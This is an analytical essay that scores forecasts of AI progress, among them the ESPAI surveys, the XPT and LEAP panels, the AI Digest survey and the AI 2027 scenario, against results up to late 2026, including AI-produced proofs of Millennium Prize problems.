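Todd, a writer who joined the LEAP panel in 2025, gave only a 7% chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. One reason was that Todd expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in the FrontierMath benchmark, and producing "genuinely novel insights".

LEAP panellists with low forecasts tended to argue the same way. One mathematician pointed out that Olympiad contestants spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career and remain unsolved. Another panellist cited the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on the problems. Many panellists with high forecasts also mentioned the Olympiad, but took the gold medals as a sign that rapid progress would continue. The most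 optimistic quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance by 2040, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

The pessimists were right that competition problems and research problems are very different, but they overestimated how long AI would take to get from one to the other. In the 2016 ESPAI, the median forecasts for matching the best Putnam competitors and for proving publishable theorems were 15 years apart. In the 2022 survey, they were ten years apart. AI disproved the unit distance conjecture ten months after reaching Olympiad gold, and solved a Millennium problem 14 months after reaching it.

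One likely reason is that a famous open problem may need less invention than people assume. OpenAI's agents extended an existing method. The Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, as the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta, and hardly anyone could readily recall all of it. In March 2026 Tao said that solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would surely take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. One might expect a system trained on nearly everything mathematicians have written to make such connections, though Tao later guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

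The amount of work a company can buy also matters. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, as much as eleven people working 2,000 hours a year for 40 years. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a mathematician's, but the comparison weakens the argument that these problems are out of reach because they can take up a career. Lean also helps, because it lets a computer reject a wrong step without waiting for an expert to read it, and researchers in most other fields have no similar tool.

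It is still possible that the gap exists and that AI found a way around it. Williams writes that the Riemann proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in classical terms but doesn't prove any of them outright. Tao ranked the three results announced on 20 November by how well "digested" they were, and put the Riemann proof last (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

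A few people did expect rapid progress. Todd mentions Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose July 2025 prediction Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy". But most forecasters stayed cautious even after September 2026. According to Williams, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof in November, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81. The short deadline was a fairly good reason for a low probability, but forecasters could no longer cite a gap between exercises and research.

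### Whether AI has done Nobel-quality science

The AGI-09 group's median date for Nobel-quality science was 2045. Scoring that forecast requires deciding how much human help is acceptable, whether one result is enough, and whether proofs count, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. A reasonable standard is that an AI supplied most of the decisive ideas behind a result that would probably have won a top prize if people had produced it alone.

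Counting AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, would make the milestone too easy to meet, since by the same reasoning one could credit a microscope with the discoveries people made by using it. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, and the decisive ideas were theirs. They chose the problem and designed the network, which then made one kind of prediction very well.

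The results of 2026 are a better case, and it would be odd to rank them below the usual standard for a Nobel Prize. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only earlier solution to a Millennium problem, earned him a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, which he declined. The Riemann hypothesis was even more famous, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement of its proof "a moment of enormous historic significance".

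People chose the problems and developed some of the methods, but Nobel laureates also work on questions that others raised and use methods that others invented. Human involvement is a stronger objection to crediting AI with the Riemann proof, because Alpöge steered the search, than to crediting it with the Navier–Stokes proof, where the people in charge weren't acting as experts. OpenAI's hundreds of October results make it hard to argue that AI succeeds only when a brilliant mathematician guides it.

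It is harder to answer the objection that mathematics isn't the kind of science the Nobel Prizes reward. A physicist or biologist has to decide which experiment is worth doing, get equipment to work and interpret messy data, and no program can certify that the conclusion is right. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison is flattering to AI, but it also suggests a reason for doubt, since Deep Blue could only play chess. Proving a stated theorem in Lean is a little like playing a game with fixed rules, although it requires a far wider range of ideas.

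It seems wrong to make human understanding of a proof a condition here, although understanding is certainly one of the aims of science. A theorem is equally true before anyone has understood its proof, and people have sometimes needed years to absorb a difficult proof by a human author. Some mathematicians would still say that a proof nobody understands is only part of the job, and the Clay institute looks forward to a "struggle to establish a rigorous human understanding" of the Riemann proof.

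On balance, AI has reached the milestone in mathematics but probably not in the natural sciences, where there is no equally clear case of an AI supplying most of the decisive ideas. Since the Nobel science prizes are for physics, chemistry and medicine, many of the AGI-09 respondents probably had those fields in mind. Interpolating between the group's dates, as for the Turing test, gives about a 20% chance of reaching the milestone by 2026. If mathematics counts, the signed error is −19 years and the Brier score is 0.65. If it doesn't, the forecast is still open and its Brier score so far is 0.04.

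On the looser reading of each milestone, the group's median dates for the school test, the Turing test and Nobel-quality science were in the right order. The group expected the sequence to start in 2030 and take 15 years, but it started in about 2023 and took about three years.

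## One survey repeated from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts asks AI researchers almost the same questions in every round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), so readers can compare forecasts across rounds. Between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, the expected dates for most tasks in language, coding, games and the arts moved later, just before AI learned to do many of them. Mathematics was unusual because its dates moved much earlier.

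### The rounds and the people who answered

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Tasks to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 32 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 32 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 39 |

A fourth round in December 2024 drew 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

In 2016 and 2022, the surveyors wrote to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 they added four more venues and contacted about 20,000 people. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the others, so the larger pool probably doesn't explain much of the change in that year's forecasts.

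Each respondent in 2023 dated only four of the 39 tasks, so each task got about 250 answers. If the 2022 round divided its tasks in the same way, each got about 90 answers, and only half of those came from people asked to name a year. A change of two or three years in one task's median could easily be noise, but a similar change across most of the 32 tasks is less likely to be.

The 15% response rate is higher than expected for a mailing of this size. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% but would predict only about 10% for a mailing this large. The surveyors paid respondents, sent many reminders and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023, about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end.

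*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys like this may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field, but the little evidence available suggests that a more representative sample might have given slightly earlier dates. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level AI sooner.

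### Twelve tasks in language, coding, games and the arts

The medians in this table are as Alexander lists them, and so are the dates of achievement up to 2023.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | First done, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech in many accents | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer factual questions that are easy to look up | 2021 | 2026.5 | 2022 |
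| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Translate like a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | about 2024 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2020 | 2025 | apparently not yet |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | apparently not yet |
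| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | unclear |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2046 | 2032 | apparently not yet |

The last few verdicts are judgement calls. No single result shows when language models began translating common languages as well as a bilingual amateur, so 2024 could be off by a year either way. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached StarCraft's top league in 2019, but it got its information from the game's software, whereas the survey required a program that plays from the screen image.

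It is even harder to judge whether AI has reached the song milestone. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, led Billboard's chart of country music downloads, which takes only a few thousand sales. That chart isn't the Top 40, but the survey asked about a song *good enough* to get there, and chart position also depends on promotion and on whether listeners mind that a machine made the song. The novel milestone is hard to judge for the same reason.

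By these verdicts, the 2016 respondents did well on the tasks in this table. Four tasks came early, two came in the expected year, two came a year late, and two are overdue. The 2022 respondents did worse, despite having six more years of evidence. Eight of the 12 tasks came before the median forecast date, and two are overdue.

### Alexander's scoring in 2023

Alexander noticed this difference in June 2023, when he scored both rounds on all 32 tasks. He counted six tasks for which the 2016 respondents' dates were too early and six for which they were too late. The dates he gives put seven tasks behind their forecasts, five of them overdue and two that arrived a year after their medians, but this doesn't affect the point. Only Angry Birds fell outside the range between the respondents' 10% and 90% dates, and he found the accuracy "mind-boggling".

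Some of that accuracy comes from how he summarised the answers. In his summary, the 2016 respondents predicted the history essay for 2023, the year it happened. Katja Grace's team averaged the curves from the same survey and put the essay 9.6 years away, in early 2026, which was about three years too late. For Python code the two summaries differ in the other direction, and the averaged curves come closer to the true date. Whether a group was right to the year can therefore depend on the choices Adamczewski describes for summarising its answers.

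The 2022 respondents' forecasts looked much worse. Alexander counted nine tasks that AI had managed earlier than they expected and none that came later. Eight of the nine came before the date by which respondents had given them even a 10% chance of happening.

AI had already reached some of the milestones before the 2022 survey began. Researchers in that survey expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had beaten professional players in 2019, and Alexander and his fellow judges agreed that this met the milestone. The researchers also expected AI to write simple Python code and sort unfamiliar objects into groups in 2025, though it had done both in 2021.

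These may have been accidental trick questions. AI Impacts had kept them so that the survey rounds would match, and a respondent who saw poker on a list of future achievements might reasonably have assumed that the question meant something harder. Alexander tested this explanation by looking at tasks that nobody had publicly done when the survey closed. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the judges decided that it met five of the milestones. Respondents had expected those five to take four, five, five, nine and ten years.

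The comparison is good, though those five tasks weren't quite in the future either. The survey counted a task as feasible if a lab could do it within a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, so it could evidently have done all five within a year of July, and the right answer was strictly zero years. Few people outside OpenAI could have known that. Anyone could have looked up the poker result, though the more charitable explanation for missing it is that someone who works on computer vision has no particular reason to follow poker.

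Alexander found a low correlation, 0.15, between the expected and actual order of the tasks, but the estimate is imprecise. With 32 tasks, it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to nearly 0.5. Half of the 32 medians also fell in the same year, 2027, so the respondents had barely ranked the tasks.

### Platt's law

Alexander uses Platt's law to explain why researchers did so well in 2016 and so badly in 2022 on the same questions. The law is named after Charles Platt, who observed that people always forecast human-level AI about 30 years from the time they are speaking. Thirty years is soon enough to interest listeners, but far enough away that the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can criticize a wrong forecast.

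The same habit could affect forecasts for smaller tasks. Suppose a researcher says "six years" to mean that a problem is hard but not hopeless. The researcher will predict 2022 if asked in 2016, and 2028 if asked in 2022. If an AI system then does the task in 2023, the first prediction is off by one year and the second by five, even though the researcher knew no more in 2016 than in 2022.

The median change in the expected dates between the two rounds was three years later. Every date would have moved six years later if the habit fully explained the answers, and none would have moved if researchers had learned nothing new and stood by their dates. The average change was only about one year later, because the dates for two mathematical tasks and the bestselling novel moved so much earlier. Only seven of the 32 tasks were expected to be at least as many years away in 2022 as they had been in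 2016.

Many of the medians on Alexander's list are also round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and another six exactly ten. Eight tasks went from ten years to five, so their dates moved by only one year, from 2026 to 2027. This fits the idea that people choose a number of years that sounds right, without working out a date. But the most common median had halved, so the researchers surveyed in 2022 did think AI was closer than those surveyed in 2016 had.

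Moving a date later isn't always a mistake. A forecaster who thinks a task has a 13% chance of being done in any given year will put the 50% date five years away. If six years pass without success and the forecaster learns nothing else, the chance per year is still 13%, so the new date is five years from then. This reasoning could justify the revised date for Angry Birds, but not the one for poker, where the expected wait grew from three years to five after a program had already won.

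### Were eight surprises too many?

If a calibrated group forecasts 32 tasks, about three should be achieved before the dates by which the group gave them a 10% chance, but eight were. If the tasks were independent, a calibrated group would have about a 1.2% chance of seeing eight or more, so this looks like a clear failure of calibration.

Censoring explains why Alexander found no late tasks, but not why he found eight surprises. He was writing in June 2023, and the earliest median date in the 2022 round was 2024, so no task could have been late yet. The calculation for surprises already includes all 32 tasks, and those still open in 2023 could only add to the total. Fewer than three surprises should have turned up within a year of the survey, since many of the 10% dates must still have been in the future.

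More importantly, AI had already done four of the listed tasks before the 2022 survey opened: poker, Python, grouping objects, and building a 3D model of a scene from a video. Researchers' errors on these tasks show a failure to keep up with results outside their own specialties, rather than a failure of foresight. Of the other 28 tasks, AI did seven between the survey and June 2023. If each task independently had a 10% chance of being done by its 10% date, the chance of at least seven beating their dates would be about 2%. If only the five tasks done by ChatGPT beat their dates, the corresponding chance is 14%.

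The result also depends on the judges' decisions. One of the five tasks was explaining an AI's choice of moves in a computer game. ChatGPT can produce an explanation that satisfies a reader, but it may not give the real reason for a move. Grace and colleagues report that 61% of respondents in 2023 thought it unlikely that users would be able to learn an AI's true reasons for its choices by 2028. Another of the five was learning to sort lists of numbers far longer than any in training, which a chatbot does unreliably unless it writes a program. A stricter judge who rejected both would reduce the eight surprises to six, and the chance of six or more among 32 independent tasks is 9%.

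The biggest problem with this calculation is that the tasks weren't independent. One chatbot did five of them at once. For 32 independent tasks with a 10% chance each, the expected number of surprises is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 1.7, so eight is nearly three standard deviations above the expected number. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation rises to 4.6, and eight is only about one standard deviation above. The 0.2 is a guess, but it doesn't seem high for a list with so many language tasks.

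So the eight surprises are good evidence that researchers didn't expect ChatGPT, but rather weak evidence that their probabilities were too low in general. A better test of the probabilities is to wait and then count every task, including those AI hasn't done.

A rough version of that test is now possible. Straight lines drawn through the 2022 medians give about 11 expected successes by the end of 2026 among the 28 tasks still open when the survey began. AI has now done at least 11 of them, so on this count the 2022 respondents got the total right. The 11 are the seven from Alexander's list, translation, the 5 km race, the Putnam contest and, arguably, publishable theorems.

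The count is probably too low, though. AI may have been able to do several other tasks for a year or more without anyone running a decisive test, such as reading a passage aloud so that nobody can tell it from a human recording, or writing a new song that could pass for one of Taylor Swift's. If six of these count, the total is 17, compared with an expected 11, and the respondents underestimated the pace of progress. Even then, their forecasts look less wrong than they did in June 2023.

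### New respondents or new opinions

The survey's forecasts can shift between rounds without anyone changing their mind. Only 45 of the roughly 740 people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016. Machine learning had grown enormously in between, and newcomers to the field may have had different views.

Asking the same people again avoids this problem. In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues re-contacted people who had answered the 2016 survey and also surveyed a new sample of researchers. Of the 2,652 people in the new sample, 524 took part, and their views were similar to those of the 2016 group. Among the people re-contacted, the date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. This 14-year delay is much longer than Platt's law would predict over three years, but the group was so small that the change wasn't statistically significant. The result at least hints that individual researchers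 move their dates later, and that the later dates in 2022 didn't come only from new respondents.

In 2023 the dates generally moved earlier instead of later. Grace and colleagues found that, of the 32 tasks repeated from the previous year's survey, 21 had moved earlier and 11 later, with an average change of one year earlier. The two rounds were about 14 months apart, so under Platt's law the dates should have moved more than a year later. The typical wait had therefore shrunk by over two years in about 14 months, after shrinking by only three years in the previous six. According to AI Impacts, the date for writing a bestselling novel moved to about 2030, less than half as far away as before. The date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier.

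Researchers changed their answers a lot after seeing ChatGPT, which is the best evidence against the view that they just recite a comfortable number. The change is less impressive as forecasting, because it came after ChatGPT's release. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 still had later dates in 2023. The 2016 respondents had never heard of a large language model, yet they were on the whole more optimistic about these tasks than the 2023 respondents.

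AI Impacts added seven tasks to the 2023 survey, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. Respondents gave each of these two at least an even chance of being feasible by 2028. AI coding agents could do both by 2026, so these forecasts were also somewhat too late, though by less than those for mathematics.

AI Impacts subtitled its report on the 2024 round "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but the expected date for the one milestone Todd picks out from it, an unsolved mathematical problem, had moved later. The report took 21 months to publish, and AI changes so quickly that by then it was mostly a record of past expectations. It came out in the same month as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

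### In defence of asking researchers

Grace and colleagues describe the respondents as experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill, and AI Impacts recommends treating their answers as rough estimates that call for closer analysis. Its main argument is that guessing is unavoidable. A government that decides whether to regulate AI now or later is already guessing how fast AI will improve, and thousands of fairly well-informed guesses are often better than one official's unstated guess.

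That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the guesses went wrong, and a lack of training in forecasting is probably not the whole reason. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, where practised forecasters compete for points. Their forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points on average, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. The AI questions may just have been harder. Still, the XPT superforecasters were skilled at forecasting, and their forecasts about the Olympiad were worse than the AI experts' forecasts.

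Respondents may have lacked specialised knowledge. A respondent in 2022 needed to know about one result from 2019 to date the poker milestone well. Knowing how OpenAI's unreleased models were performing would have helped with the five milestones that ChatGPT met. Most people who publish at a large AI conference know neither, because they work on something else, and the surveyors assign the tasks at random. A panel in which only specialists dated each task might do better, though the specialists would be few and might be biased in favour of their own subject. ESPAI instead samples the field's general opinion, which on most of these tasks seems to have lagged behind what the best-informed researchers already knew.

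## Forecasts made since 2022 and how they scored

Several research groups now ask people to forecast test scores, company revenue and other AI figures a few months or years ahead. Many of the deadlines have passed, and different kinds of forecaster often answered the same questions, so one can compare their accuracy directly. Most of the questions are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for scoring AI systems.

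### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The first of these contests took place shortly before ChatGPT was released. In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional superforecasters what the best AI system would score a year later on MATH, a set of competition math problems. They expected a score of 12.7% by June 2022, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored about 50% that month.

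Steinhardt ran the contest again for 2023, and his own forecasts did well. The best MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had expected slightly too much progress. The best result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, was 86.4%. It fell at the 66th percentile, so he had expected slightly too little. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that machine-learning researchers' forecasts had also improved by the second year, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

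The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger comparison, the XPT, between June and October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of those were about AI results on MATH, MMLU, the International Mathematical Olympiad, and QuALITY, which tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages. The institute reports the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

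| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but it is hard to say by how much, because that depends on how closely the results were linked. If the results were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000, a difference of a factor of about 65. But better language models raise scores on all four tests at once. If the other three results always came with the Olympiad medal, the chances would be 8.6% and 2.3%, a difference of less than a factor of four.

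The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, which was twice the superforecasters' figure and 60 times the actual amount. They expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, and this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. Their better record on AI may therefore owe as much to general optimism about technology as to any knowledge of language models.

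Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Taken individually, neither beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not trend extrapolation.

Many of the questions suited the simple rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison also pools all the subjects, so it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the MATH result. A forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate for AI benchmarks.

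### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered an invitation from the website AI Digest to forecast AI progress in 2025, according to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). Most came from the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the participants as fairly junior. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% by 2040.

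Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly good.

| Benchmark | Score shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result at end of 2025 | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
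| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a reference solution by human experts. On the other four benchmarks, the median forecast missed by about 10 percentage points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by about 40.

The almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors cancelled when Epoch AI combined the two groups.

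Two of the other misses may have come from the starting figures. The surveyors told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, because they didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. On SWE-Bench Verified, some respondents started from the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3. Binksmith and colleagues didn't accept that figure because the model had been allowed five attempts at each problem. A forecaster who starts from 72% when the comparable figure is 62% will probably end up too high, even if they have a good idea of how fast scores rise.

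Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result on each of the five benchmarks, and the average of 81% was close to the ideal 80%. But this is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because all the ranges for a benchmark were tested against the same result, such as the 130 ranges for one Cybench score. On company revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

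Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The result was $30.4 billion. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was again out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the combined figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold from the corrected start. Tripling from that start would have given $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

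They made the opposite mistake about public opinion. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The share rose only to about 0.6%. This is a demanding measure of concern, because someone can be very worried about AI and still be more worried about prices.

The survey asked only three questions about dangerous abilities, so the verdict on one of them can change the score considerably. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's rating of its models' risk would rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three ratings as having risen, which gives a Brier score of 0.26. But Binksmith and colleagues had planned to leave the weapons question unresolved because OpenAI changed its rating system in April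 2025. Without that question, the score is 0.14.

### What LEAP's panel expected

LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, has more eminent members. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the panel's 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a US government-sponsored forecasting tournament.

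Each month the panellists answer a new set of questions and explain their reasoning. For most quantities they give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, so readers can tell whether a low forecast came from confidence or from uncertainty. Across the first three surveys, about half of the total variation came from individuals' uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between them.

AI has already reached or nearly reached several of the levels that the median expert expected much later.

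| Measure | When asked | Median expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2025 | 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Nov–Dec 2025 | 14% by end of 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

Only 23% of the experts expected AI to score at least 90% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI had passed that by the end of 2025.

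However, the benchmark changed while these forecasts were open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A correct solution gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so some of the later rise may have come from more accurate scoring. The forecasts would still have been far too low, because a score of 94% leaves little doubt that the models can solve the problems.

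The evidence from LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming tasks, is weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the level expected for 2030 almost as soon as panellists had submitted their answers. But the hard section had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the article, and the model solved five. With so few problems, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The reader also noted that earlier models had solved three different problems between them, though none had solved more than one. Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, so the forecasts were surely too low, but the exact size of the error is unknown.

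METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a system can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. An 80% time horizon of three hours means that the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest 80% time horizon of any system was an hour and a half when the survey opened. Three weeks later, while the survey was still open, the longest horizon had doubled and was close to what all three groups surveyed expected for December.

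Forecasters with excellent records had the same trouble. In January 2026, when the best model's 50% time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, predicted that the best would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra considered this much too low because a new model had reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). The new model's estimate had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, since METR has few tasks that long. The jump was therefore good evidence that progress was fast, but the rate remained very uncertain.

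### Todd's scoring of the groups

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while experts had done better but still predicted progress that was too slow. Company leaders had been somewhat too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, a better forecast would have been six to 18 months.

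Todd found the same pattern in revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own median forecast was $225 billion for all the frontier companies, though Todd accepts this may prove too high. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year in September.

The record on AI use at work is less clear. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, which was too low, as Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. But the surveyors had shown them a starting figure of 2%, so they were predicting that use would double. The economists who produced that starting figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%. Measured from the middle of that range, 4.1%, use grew by only about 40%, less than the panellists predicted.

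Some of Todd's examples are censored, because a forecast for 2030 can already prove too low but not yet too high. Those with deadlines that have passed or nearly passed also point towards underestimation, but there are only a handful of them.

Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too low, and these are more useful than the ranking of groups. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Second, people misjudge growth in low scores. Under steady proportional growth, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who adds two points every six months will predict 10% a year and a half later, while someone who doubles the score each time will predict 32%. Doubling can't continue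 near 100%, but most of the tests in question started far below that.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

The best-known forecast of very rapid progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might automate coding and then AI research, leading to systems far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario's progress would take about 18 months.

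The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted. Time horizons grew at the predicted pace by one reading and at two-thirds of that pace by another, because the scenario's original graph contained an error.

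The result was 58–66% when averaged within categories first, and 75% as a plain average of the individual predictions. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75% after seeing more data. By August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the range at 70–90%. Some of that increase is probably because they had dropped old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, which removed the poor SWE-Bench result.

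The scenario was also wrong about politics. In it, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, which hasn't happened as far as its authors can tell. They say their biggest error was overestimating public concern about AI, though they suspect they chose a poor measure of it. The AI Digest respondents used a similar measure and also guessed too high.

*AI 2027* described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, and there are more ways for events to be delayed than to speed up. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was already 2030. One would therefore expect events to run somewhat behind the scenario, and progress at 75% of its pace doesn't mean the median date was wrong by a quarter. Todd rates the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

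Company leaders have made bolder claims with dates attached. AI Forecast Ledger marks three of them for 2025 as missed:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would write 90% of code.
- Elon Musk said AI would be smarter than any single human.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI agents would join the workforce.

The last verdict is debatable. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite an Anthropic announcement that Claude Code, its coding agent, was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025, which suggests that many companies were using such agents. Amodei's date was wrong, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs, so for companies like his own the change came perhaps a year late. No similar evidence supports Musk's claim.

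Todd describes leaders as only slightly too optimistic. Based on these cases, that seems plausible for Amodei and Altman but generous for Musk. The ledger had settled five forecasts by August 2026 and counted only one as a hit. That is a poor rate, but the ledger covers "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than average, and it gives no credit for near misses. Leaders seldom state probabilities, so their forecasts usually can't be given Brier scores.

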